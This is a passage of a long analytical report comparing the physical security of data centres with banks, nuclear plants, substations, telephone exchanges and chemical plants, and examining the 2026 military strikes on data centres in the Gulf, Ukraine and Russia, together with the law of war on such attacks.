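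Encryption can remove a stolen disk's value to a thief, roughly as dye does for a stolen banknote, but neither would discourage a saboteur. The BKA put the total damage from the German attacks at about €110 million in 2022, far more than the cash stolen, and in Baden-Württemberg too the damage to buildings exceeded the loot. A bank that suffers such damage can still consider its defences partly successful if the thief gets nothing, but a data centre operator could not, because the damage might be all the attacker wanted.

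### When thieves robbed data centres

Data centres have been robbed too, and two robberies in 2007 involved violence or threats against staff. In October, robbers injured the night manager at CI Host's colocation site in Chicago, which burglars had repeatedly targeted, and took at least 20 servers. Some customers complained that the company took days to tell them about the robbery. In December, robbers tied up staff at a Verizon Business data centre in London and stole computer equipment.

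Some of the lessons are familiar to banks. A small night shift needs a way to verify unexpected visitors and to call for help without confronting anyone. After a first theft, someone senior has to make sure the site fixes whatever allowed it. At a bank, this is one purpose of the security officer's yearly report to the board. Colocation customers also need a contract that requires the data centre's owner to tell them promptly about a theft, because the stolen machines may hold their data.

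Both cases are almost 20 years old and happened at shared sites in cities, so they are poor evidence about a modern cloud campus. The equipment thieves could steal has since become far more valuable. One advanced AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, several times the average haul from a bank robbery. Even so, well-documented robberies of AI chips from working data centres are hard to find.

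Good security may be one reason, but stolen chips are also harder to use than cash. A buyer needs compatible equipment, and serial numbers can reveal where a chip came from. Owners and insurers concerned about theft also have to consider deliveries, because chips spend time in warehouses and lorries, where the data centre's fences and guards don't protect them.

### Which comparison is fair

The table compares two familiar parts of a bank with the two kinds of building that hold its computers. The legal minimums come from US law.

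| | Bank branch | Bank vault | Bank's own data centre | Large commercial data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Open in business hours; some branches control the door | None, except escorted customers with deposit boxes | None | None; colocation customers and contractors may enter |
| Guards | Uncommon | Usually relies on an alarm and the police | Varies; no separate public count | Usually around the clock, often unarmed |
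| Barriers | Locks and counters | Walls and door, often with a tested grade | Fences, locked doors and access checks; varies by site | Several layers from fence to rack |
| Legal minimum | Security officer, written programme and basic devices | A secure space for cash, with no set grade | Safeguards for customers' information | No general minimum for physical security; contracts and particular laws may set one |
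| Testing | The bank must test its devices | Laboratories attack samples of graded products | Large financial firms often hire penetration testers | Audits; large cloud companies also hire penetration testers |
| Attack frequency | 1,362 US bank robberies in 2023 | No recent separate count; five bank burglaries in one US quarter around 2011 | No separate count | Few publicly known attacks; no complete count |
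| Effect of a successful attack | Usually a few thousand dollars lost; distress and occasional injuries | Loss of cash and customers' valuables | Payments may stop unless a back-up takes over | Many customers may lose service unless failover works |

A large commercial data centre is clearly better guarded than a bank branch against a stranger who walks in, because a branch has to admit strangers to do its work. Most bank robberies take advantage of this and involve little force. According to Pinkerton, from 2019 to 2023 robbers used a written note in 58% of cases and showed or used a firearm in 14%. Violence occurred in about 3%. A data centre with no public counter avoids most of this kind of crime even without guards.

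Attack rates for data centres and banks are hard to compare. The Uptime Institute's 2017 survey found two successful intrusions, or 0.8 a year for every 100 members, while American banks had about 1.8 robberies for every 100 branches. If members run several sites each, the rate per 100 data centres must be lower than 0.8. Some of the intruders may also have wanted only a short cut, whereas every bank robber wanted money.

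A bank's vault is a better comparison for physical barriers. Its owner can cite an independent test of how long the door resists a break-in, while data centre operators seldom publish such tests. The bank therefore has better evidence of its protection, though this doesn't show that a data centre is easier to break into. A vault is also simpler to protect, because cash keeps its value during a power cut, while a data centre needs electricity to operate.

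The fairest comparison for a large data centre as a whole building is with a bank's own data centre, which holds similar machines and data, has no walk-in customers and must also keep a service running. There is too little public evidence to tell which of the two is better guarded, and much probably depends on the site. Given the range of protection that Ascierto and Traver describe, a bank that moved out of a small computer room could end up better protected at a major cloud provider, or worse protected in rented space in a shared office block.

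Banks increasingly rely on commercial data centres themselves. Many already rent computers or space in them, and American clearing companies have regulators' consent to move core systems to a public cloud. If those computers stop, a branch with a full vault may be unable to check a customer's balance or approve a withdrawal. The security officer required by the 1968 law could protect every branch well and still have no direct control over the data centre they all depend on. The bank has to obtain protection for that building through its contract, and keep a tested back-up in case the contract is not enough.

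### What data would settle it

The FBI's bank-crime reports would be a useful model for data centres because they record losses, injuries and the victim's protections as well as the number of crimes. Other figures in Security Magazine, from around 2012, list 1,084 robbed institutions with cameras, 1,069 with alarms and 55 with guards. Similar records for data centres would be more useful if they also covered sites without incidents, because analysts could then compare guarded and unguarded sites of the same kind. The published bank figures do not allow this comparison.

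Crime figures cannot show whether a site would stop a determined attacker. Timed exercises would test the critics' claims about commercial data centres. Repeating them at bank vaults and banks' own data centres, with the same defined attacker, could also settle the comparison with banks.

The comparison would also have to count losses to the same groups of people. Bank-robbery figures record what the robber took from the bank, but when a data centre stops, much of the loss falls on customers who cannot pay, trade or work. An insurer that compared only the owners' claims would understate the data centre's risk to everyone else.

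## How do nuclear plants, substations and telephone exchanges compare?

The rules for nuclear power plants describe an attacker that a site must be able to defeat, and the regulator tests this with mock attacks. American bank rules and the common data-centre standards describe no such attacker. Operators of substations, telephone exchanges and chemical plants have lighter duties or none. Governments have usually intervened because damage would endanger the public, because nothing could replace the site, or because an attack changed people's minds.

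### Nuclear plants

Nuclear fuel stays hot and highly radioactive after a reactor shuts down. An attacker who stopped the cooling could melt the fuel and release radiation over nearby towns. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) calls this radiological sabotage. Nuclear plants have guards because of this danger, rather than to protect the electricity supply, which spare power stations can replace.

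The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the American rules. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* sets out the design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defend against. The attackers would be well trained, willing to kill or die, and might come in one group or several. They may have help from someone who works at the plant, and they may use vehicle bombs on land or water. Plants must also protect against insiders and cyberattacks. The size of the attacking force is secret.

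eCFR's *§ 73.55 Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities* turns this description into duties. A plant must be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise the attackers at all times. At least ten armed responders must be inside the protected area around the clock, with no other duties that could interfere. Anyone trying to reach vital equipment must have to pass at least two physical barriers, and vehicle barriers must keep a vehicle bomb far enough away. Staff test each intrusion alarm in use at least once a week and their links to the local police every day.

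The plant's plan also sets time limits for the armed response. Nuclear plants keep these limits secret, as cloud companies do with their response times, but the NRC can inspect the plan and test the guards against it. An operator can therefore keep such details from attackers and still let a regulator check them.

However, since 1967 a separate federal rule has excused reactor owners from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. Edwin Lyman writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC has also never required defences against attack by jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules. These limits are consistent with the view that only a state can protect a site from another state.

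### What the mock attacks found

The NRC has regularly run mock attacks (force-on-force inspections) since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Lyman reports that by 1998 testers had visited 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of them (47%) the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown. The owners had strengthened security before the tests. All these plants had to meet federal security rules, so the results are a good reason to doubt that an audit can show whether a data centre would withstand an assault.

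The industry objected to the programme, and the NRC cancelled it in 1998 but reinstated it after dissenting staff went to the press. The NRC suspended the exercises after 11 September 2001 and introduced a redesigned version in November 2004. Congress made the exercises a legal requirement in 2005.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how mock attacks on nuclear plants worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked round the site and used a model of it to rehearse attacks with the guards. They then designed scenarios to test possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. In the exercise itself, a mock force tried to reach the plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying it. One group of guards defended the plant with simulated weapons, while a second group provided its actual security.

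The NRC carried out 33 of these exercises in 2025, including some at a site that processes nuclear fuel. It judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise the guards prevent the worst outcome but lose some of the equipment they were defending. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, an average of one a year. Lyman says that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. That is roughly consistent with the NRC's results if it inspected about 18 sites a year throughout the period, as it did in 2025. All eight failures led to findings of "very low" security significance.

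The improvement since 1998 is probably real, though the methods and the assumed attackers have changed. Recent inspection results are harder to interpret. Security findings of all kinds fell by 48% in 2025, while inspections fell by only 10%, from 180 to 162. Security may have improved, but in June 2025 the NRC also told its inspectors to check only the minimum number of items, which would usually reduce the number of findings.

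### Looser rules for nuclear plants

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that will roughly halve the resources spent on security inspections, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also phase out the mock attacks it leads and instead observe those the plants run. After the inspection cycle that ends that year, it plans to observe one exercise per inspection instead of running two.

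Lyman objects that a plant designing its own test has many opportunities to make it easier. Captain David Orrik, who led the early tests, made the same objection to a similar industry proposal before 2001. Lyman also calls the change "legally dubious". The law, U.S. Code's *§ 2210d. Security evaluations*, requires mock attacks that simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable. It also requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest, but lets the agency decide how. The NRC says it will keep the power to review and approve the scenarios. This would help, but a plant could still prepare its best guards for a test it had planned itself.

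In June 2026 the NRC also proposed to loosen the security rules themselves. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past", according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The proposal would replace many detailed requirements with goals that owners could meet in different ways, which might suit new reactor designs better. Lyman says it would also narrow the definition of radiological sabotage, so that a meltdown caused by attackers, even one as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, would not count if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits.

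NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the proposal would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. That is up to about $1 million for each of a little more than 50 plants. If a successful attack would cost, say, $100 billion, the saving is worthwhile only if the looser rules raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a plant by less than 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the decision depends on judgement.

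The proposal had apparently not taken effect by late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported then that a rule on licensing reactor designs was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's 2025 order to reform the NRC.

### Substations

Electricity substations had no national physical-security standard of this kind until after an attack in California. In April 2013, somebody shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose and disabled 17 transformers, which change voltage. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Repairs took almost four weeks and cost about $15 million.

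The Metcalf attack changed opinion because people could imagine a worse outcome. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, and losing certain substations could cause failures across the grid. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's technical rules, to produce a security standard. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November.

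CIP-014 covers a transmission substation only if losing it could make a whole region's grid unstable, split it uncontrollably or cause cascading failures. It also covers the main control centres for those substations. The owner studies which of its substations meet this test, and another party verifies the study. For those that do, the owner assesses the threats, writes a security plan and has an independent party review it. The standard does not specify what kind of attacker to plan for, or require armed guards or mock attacks. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with grid standards in most of Texas, lists regular exercises of the plans only as something companies may want to consider.

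Most substations fall outside the standard, including two in Moore County, North Carolina, that were damaged by gunfire in December 2022. About 45,000 Duke Energy customers lost power, and RTO Insider reported that more than 33,000 were still without it after the weekend. The county declared a curfew and opened a shelter. Duke finished restoring power four days after the attack.

FERC then asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites, and NERC said no. It found no evidence that broader criteria would identify more "critical" substations, according to Utility Dive. "Critical" here means critical to the regional grid, so a substation may not qualify even if losing it would leave a whole county without power for days. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether Moore County's substations needed protection, as some people there thought.

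NERC found that some companies gave too little technical justification for the decisions in their studies. A weak study can leave a site outside the rules altogether. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, describes the revision that NERC sent to FERC for approval in July 2026. Owners would have to document their methods and study how the grid behaves both immediately after a loss and once it has settled. They would also have to consider whether one attack could affect neighbouring facilities, a form of common-cause failure. The revision does not widen the range of substations that owners must consider.

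Attacks on the grid are much more common than known attacks on data centres. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count of 163 direct incidents in 2022. If there were 50,000 substations and each incident involved a different one, about one in 300 would have been affected. By one count, utilities made 185 reports to the US Department of Energy in 2023, but these included threats as well as attacks. Few incidents in either year had consequences like those in Moore County, so the totals are a better guide to how often people interfere with the grid than to how often customers lose power.

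### Telephone exchanges and cables

Telephone exchanges are the buildings where a phone company's equipment connects its customers' lines. American law has few rules on how to guard them, and most of the protection is voluntary. This is partly because many customers can use a competitor's network if one company's fails, which has given the government less reason to intervene.

Emergency calls are the main exception, because each call centre depends on particular circuits. A storm cut off emergency calls in several states in June 2012, and the Federal Communications Commission responded the next year with a rule for the companies that carry these calls. Every year they must certify that they have separate routes for critical circuits, enough backup power and reliable monitoring, or explain what they do instead. The rule covers continuity of service, not protection against intruders, and it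 did not prevent the outages after the Nashville bombing.

Theft is a bigger everyday problem for telecommunications companies than terrorism. American industry associations counted 5,770 cases of theft and vandalism against communications networks from June to December 2024, about 27 a day, and 9,770 in the first half of 2025, about 54 a day. They said the 2025 cases interrupted service for more than eight million customers. Many thieves want copper to sell as scrap and cut fibre-optic cables by mistake, which can cause as much disruption as sabotage.

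These figures come from companies that want tougher penalties, and better reporting may explain part of the increase. They are still useful to a data-centre owner, because most of the cables are outside the fence, where the site's guards cannot watch them.

### Chemical plants and the law that lapsed

The United States used to regulate security at chemical plants but has since withdrawn the rules. In 2006, with the September 2001 attacks still in mind, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at sites where an attack could release toxic gas or where terrorists could steal ingredients for weapons. The rules, like those for nuclear plants, were meant to protect the public.

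The programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, based its requirements on the potential consequences of an attack. Companies reported their holdings of listed chemicals, and the department sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers. Owners in the higher tiers had to do more, but they could choose how to meet 18 standards, such as those on fences, access, detection and staff vetting. Inspectors then checked the sites against the owners' plans. The programme covered about 3,200 sites near its end.

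Congress had authorised the programme only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired on 28 July. The government stopped inspecting facilities and checking their staff against its terrorist watch list. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could still offer advice, but owners did not have to follow it. Two years later Congress had not restored the programme.

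Researchers could have estimated how much the law contributed by comparing the same sites before and after the lapse, but the inspectors who would have recorded any decline were part of the programme that ended. Owners who had already built good fences probably kept them. Vetting, training and exercises are more likely to have declined, because they cost money every year.

### Which reasons apply to data centres

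A wrecked data centre releases no radiation. Burning batteries and diesel can endanger staff, firefighters and neighbours, but ordinary fire and environmental rules cover these hazards in many kinds of building. The direct danger to the public is therefore a weak reason to guard data centres like nuclear plants, which some people interviewed by Bloomberg Government suggested doing.

The indirect danger from a data centre can be much greater than the direct danger. If the data centre stops, a hospital may lose its records, an emergency service its maps, and a shop its means of taking payment. This harm depends on whether the service can run elsewhere, and most of the government systems in Daejeon could not. A regulator worried about this danger could accept a tested failover in place of a stronger wall. This would not work at a reactor, because a failover does not contain radiation.

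The lack of substitutes is a better reason, but it applies only to some data centres. An AI training campus may have no equivalent anywhere, and its chips, like large transformers, are slow to replace. A small data centre can also be irreplaceable if it holds the only copy of a country's land records. Regulators could borrow the first step of CIP-014 and ask owners to assess which data centres, if lost, would disrupt other services. The Moore County case shows the risk of setting the threshold too high, and NERC's review shows the risk of leaving the study to the owner without a proper check.

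The United States has not had an attack on a data centre that changed opinion as the Metcalf substation attack did. Waiting for one would be a poor way to make policy, and rules made after an attack can weaken or lapse as people forget it. The chemical programme lasted less than 17 years, and the NRC began to hand over responsibility for its mock attacks about 25 years after the attacks of 2001.

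Owners must also consider the cost of armed responders. Keeping ten on duty at all hours takes 42 people working 40-hour weeks, or perhaps 50 allowing for leave and training. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 50 people would cost $5 million a year. If a successful attack would cost $400 million, the team would pay for itself by preventing one every 80 years. But if 4,000 sites each faced such an attack that often, there would be 50 a year, far more than have been recorded in peacetime. At a $32 billion campus, if an attack could destroy a tenth of the site's value, the team would need to prevent only one in 640 years. Armed responders are hard to justify at an ordinary data centre but might be reasonable at the largest ones. Even there, an owner would have to weigh the risk that a guard shoots a lost driver or a protester.

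### Power and cables from outside the fence

Part of a data centre's risk also comes from the electricity and telecommunications companies that serve it. The owner can build a strong fence, but the utility decides how to protect the nearby substation, which CIP-014 may not cover.

Suppose a data centre has enough diesel for 48 hours and loses its grid supply for four days, about as long as the Moore County outage. It needs a fuel delivery before the end of the second day, when hospitals and water works may need the same lorries. A second grid connection helps if it comes from a different substation. Campuses with their own gas turbines depend less on the grid, but usually need a pipeline instead.

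Network cables present a similar problem, because outside customers cannot use a site they cannot reach, even if it has full power. Owners often buy connections from two companies, but both companies may rent space in the same underground duct, where one careless digger or copper thief can cut the two connections together. Owners therefore need to check where the cables run as well as who sells the service.

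These dependencies affect where money for security should go. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of an attack stopping a site is 1 in 10,000 through its own buildings, 5 in 10,000 through its power supply and 5 in 10,000 through its cables. The total is about 11 in 10,000. Better fences that halve the risk through the buildings reduce the total by less than 5%, while a separate power connection that halves the risk through the power supply reduces it by almost a quarter. Fences would still be the better purchase if the owner cared most about the equipment, because losing power or cables rarely destroys it.

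American energy regulators have started to write rules for data centres because a very large site that suddenly stops or resumes drawing power can disturb the grid for everyone else. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) describes FERC's July 2026 order for standards to deal with such risks. NERC must also decide which sites have to register with it. It has committed to file the first standards by 31 December 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). The standards are meant to protect the grid from disturbances that data centres cause, so they are unlikely to include much about fences and guards. They could still give a national regulator a list of the largest sites and a way to impose duties on their owners.

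The table sets out the American position for each sector.

| Sector | Legal duty | Defined attacker | Armed response | Testing | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Detailed federal security rules | Yes, with secret details | At least ten armed responders on site | Mock attacks, which plants are to run themselves after 2028 | Other power stations for the electricity; none for safety if radiation escapes |
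| Substations under CIP-014 | Risk study, security plan and independent review | No; owners assess the threats | Not required | No mock attacks required | Power can often take another route; large transformers are slow to replace |
| Other substations | None under CIP-014 | No | Usually the police | Up to the utility | Sometimes none for local customers |
| Telephone exchanges and cables | Reliability rules for emergency calls; security mostly voluntary | No | Usually the police | Yearly certification for emergency-call networks | Rival, mobile and satellite networks, unless they share a building or duct |
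| High-risk chemical plants | Federal security programme until it lapsed in July 2023 | No single one; duties rose with the risk tier | Not required | Federal inspections until the lapse | Other plants for many products; none for safety if toxic gas escapes |
| Large data centres | No general minimum for physical security | Not in the common standards; the voluntary SL5 draft has one | Usually unarmed guards who call the police | Audits; penetration and failover tests at some sites | Good where failover works; poor for AI training campuses and services with a single site |

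## What did the 2026 strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine show?

In 2026 at least three states attacked commercial data centres. Iran damaged Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain starting in March, Russia struck data centres in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine struck three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. The common data-centre standards do not cover attacks by an enemy state, and American reactor owners do not have to plan for them either.

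*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls the March strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting data centres. That description is more accurate for strikes than for seizures, since Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had captured the data centres of three telecoms companies two years earlier. The 2026 attacks are still the best available test of whether spare capacity makes the loss of a building tolerable, and whether states can protect what operators cannot.

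### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American bases. The next day AWS reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to 404 Media. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Firefighters in Strasbourg had also needed the power off, and AT&T's engineers in Nashville had waited for officials to let them back in.

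The Stack found that AWS named drones as the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble at its Gulf data centres. In the statement, quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, AWS said drones had directly struck two data centres in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. It listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, and expected recovery "to be prolonged".

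The sources agree that three sites suffered damage but differ on how. Fortune (2026) wrote that drones or missiles struck all three. Business Insider, cited by CRN, reported that one of the two UAE sites shut down after an indirect impact and a small fire, whereas AWS said both were hit directly.

At first the strikes severely impaired two of AWS's three availability zones in the UAE and did less harm in Bahrain. According to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*, AWS listed 25 interrupted services and 34 more that were affected. These services included the virtual machines, storage and databases that customers use to run their own software, so banking, payments and delivery apps were disrupted too. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and online platform went down, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS.

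On 3 March AWS strongly recommended that customers with workloads in the Middle East move them elsewhere immediately, restoring data from backups in other regions and redirecting traffic. It suggested regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, depending on how much delay a customer could accept and where the law allowed its data to go.

Further strikes made recovery harder. At the start of April, Iran hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, a day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, according to press reports cited in Pattanaik's (2026) *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the disruption of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS acknowledged in an internal memo that it had no timeline for a return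 to normal, according to Morales's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. Mobile Europe's *Amazon says UAE, Bahrain data centres will take months to repair* reports that AWS later estimated repairs in the UAE would take several months and suspended billing there.

In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of the Bahrain site. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's public dashboard. The claim is hard to check because the region was already offline, so a further strike would not have caused a new outage visible to outsiders.

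On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had still worked normally in early March. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. By comparison, South Korea's government had all its systems running again 95 days after the Daejeon fire, though nobody was attacking the site during repairs.

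### From Kyiv to Yandex

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, saw this as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

A drone attack on Kyiv on 23 September caused internet problems for around 100,000 households in the city and the surrounding region. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, reports that the effects varied by provider. The data centre housing Utels' core equipment lost power, but Utels restored service to most customers in about two hours. Pautina, which reported hits on several of its sites, temporarily lost nearly half its network. Crazy Network lost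 service as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region after what it described as a strike on a building where networks exchange traffic.

On 25 September Russia damaged a data centre that the telecoms company Datagroup runs in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike forced Cosmonova to shut its data centre in another office building, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). On 1 October the parent company of dline.ua confirmed that a strike had destroyed its Kyiv data centre, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026).

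Ukraine then attacked Yandex three times in four days. On 8 October drones started a fire at its data centre in Sasovo, which stopped work completely. Nobody was hurt. On 9 October drones knocked out several modules of a second site, in Kaluga, and on 11 October they took a third, near Vladimir, fully offline. These were three of Yandex's six large data centres. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

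Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine, along with taxi, food delivery, email and payment services, and rents computers to other companies. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists the effects. Some Yandex Pay users reported that they could not reach their money, and one wrote that they had none for food. The company replied that the funds were safe but could not say when it would restore everything. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or meals. The outage also affected news sites, a restaurant chain, an airport, services that monitor the blood sugar of people with diabetes, and other businesses, including major banks and retailers.

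All three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models were in the two data centres that stopped completely. The sites are in different regions, yet Yandex lost the use of all three machines within four days. Their condition was still uncertain on 12 October. The repairs would reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*. The machines are modest by current standards; the most powerful ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and later fell out of the top hundred.

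### Which services kept running

Services did best when they had a copy the attackers had not reached, or could make one quickly. Datagroup already had its backup sites. Careem, a Dubai company best known for taxis, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers set up again elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

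These cases support the cloud engineers' view that keeping copies elsewhere matters more than building stronger walls. A stronger fence would not have helped Careem. However, the last group of customers relied partly on luck, because they copied their data out of a damaged region after the attack. Others could not retrieve their only copy from a damaged building, and some have lost that data permanently.

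Cloud customers usually plan for the loss of one zone in a region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that such plans failed when two zones in the UAE were lost at the same time. An online shop there could have paid for a running standby in a second zone and still gone offline. AWS said the damage in Bahrain also went beyond what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

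Yandex had prepared for the loss of a site too. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*, citing BBC News Russian, reports that the company regularly shut down one of its six data centres as a drill and shifted the load to the others. If the sites were equal in size and had just enough spare capacity for that drill, losing two would leave capacity for only 80% of the normal load, not counting the damage in Kaluga. After the third strike, Yandex put its cloud into emergency mode. The analyst Eldar Murtazin took this to mean that the company had "run out of spare capacity".

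Repair time explains much of the difference between the drill and the war. A company that can survive the loss of one site can withstand ordinary breakdowns if it repairs each one before the next occurs. The strikes on Yandex came one to two days apart, and the repairs may take months. Spare capacity gave Yandex time after the first attack, but the company could not replace that capacity before the next one.

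AWS was in a stronger position than Yandex because its other regions were far from the war and had room for the customers who moved there. Yandex told its customers to arrange backup capacity with three Russian competitors. That could help a news site, but the competitors might not have room for many of Yandex's customers at once if they had built their data centres only for their own. Feoktistov (2026) argues in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* that excessive regulation under the "sovereign internet" policy hampers Russian companies. When a country is at war, rules that keep data within its borders also prevent companies from moving that data somewhere safer.

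The press reports failures more than successes, as it does with accidental fires, so the proportion of services that survived the strikes was probably higher than the coverage suggests.

### Whether nearby sites count as independent

Iran disabled two of AWS's three zones in the UAE in the same wave of attacks, despite the distance between them. The separation still helped some customers, because the third zone worked normally at first and gave them time to move elsewhere. For wartime planning, though, three zones in one region are more like a single site than three independent ones.

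Even a backup in a second region may be too close. AWS has separate regions in Bahrain and the UAE, several hundred kilometres apart. A bank in Dubai that kept its spare copy in Bahrain would have met most definitions of geographic separation. But it could have lost both copies by April, because both countries host American forces and Iran was at war with the United States.

The Yandex sites were in three different regions of Russia, roughly 200 kilometres or more apart. That is well beyond the usual range of synchronous copying, but it did not protect them from an enemy that could reach all three. The data centres struck in Kyiv were much closer together.

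Two sites can be far apart and still be exposed to the same attacker. A better test than distance is whether the same enemy has the means and a reason to attack both, which depends partly on who owns them. An Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia as well as AWS. A customer in the Gulf who moved from AWS to another provider on the list, in the same city, would have avoided AWS's technical faults but would still have relied on a named target. For many organisations, the simplest remedy would be a spare copy in a country outside the conflict, where the law permits one.

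### What state defences achieved

The states concerned had air defences, which intercepted many missiles and drones. On one day in spring, the UAE reported stopping 15 missiles and four drones, but a drone attack still caused a serious fire in an oil zone. Russia reported destroying 43 Ukrainian drones on 27 September, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), but the strike on Sasovo came 11 days later.

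Air defence may have prevented some data centre outages, but nobody knows how many of the intercepted drones were heading for a data centre. Even in a country that spends heavily on defence, an operator still needs a copy elsewhere.

Governments reacted by trying to protect the remaining sites. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, called the attacks on Yandex "unprecedented" and planned to secure the company's other facilities with the defence ministry's help. Moscow had already tightened its demands on operators in an August decree, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. By September, the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building them would test Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the largest sites are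 impractical to bury.

The prospect of retaliation did not prevent the attacks either. Russia struck Ukrainian data centres for two weeks although Ukraine had long-range drones of its own, and Ukraine then hit Yandex. Iran presented its July strike on Bahrain as retaliation for American strikes on another kind of infrastructure, a nuclear power plant under construction. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney had called a missile strike on a data centre "beyond the pale". Within 18 months such strikes had become part of two wars. But no great power has yet made such a strike on another in peacetime, which is the case the deterrence proposals address.

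### When the law of war allows an attack

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a civilian object unless it meets the definition of a military objective. Just Security, an online American law journal, quotes the rule from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions: "Civilian objects shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals." Just Security considers the rule customary law, so it also binds states such as Iran that have not ratified the treaty.

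An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. According to Just Security, economic importance or political usefulness is not enough. An enemy therefore may not destroy a data centre merely because its loss would hurt the country's economy.

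Most of the difficulty comes from data centres that serve both military and civilian users. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a commercial data centre is not obviously military but can become a military objective through its use or purpose. On the usual reading, a building that meets the legal test for a military objective counts as one even if most of its customers are civilians. If the military uses only one building on a campus, the others keep their protection. The effects on civilians who depend on the targeted building are considered at the next stage of the legal analysis.

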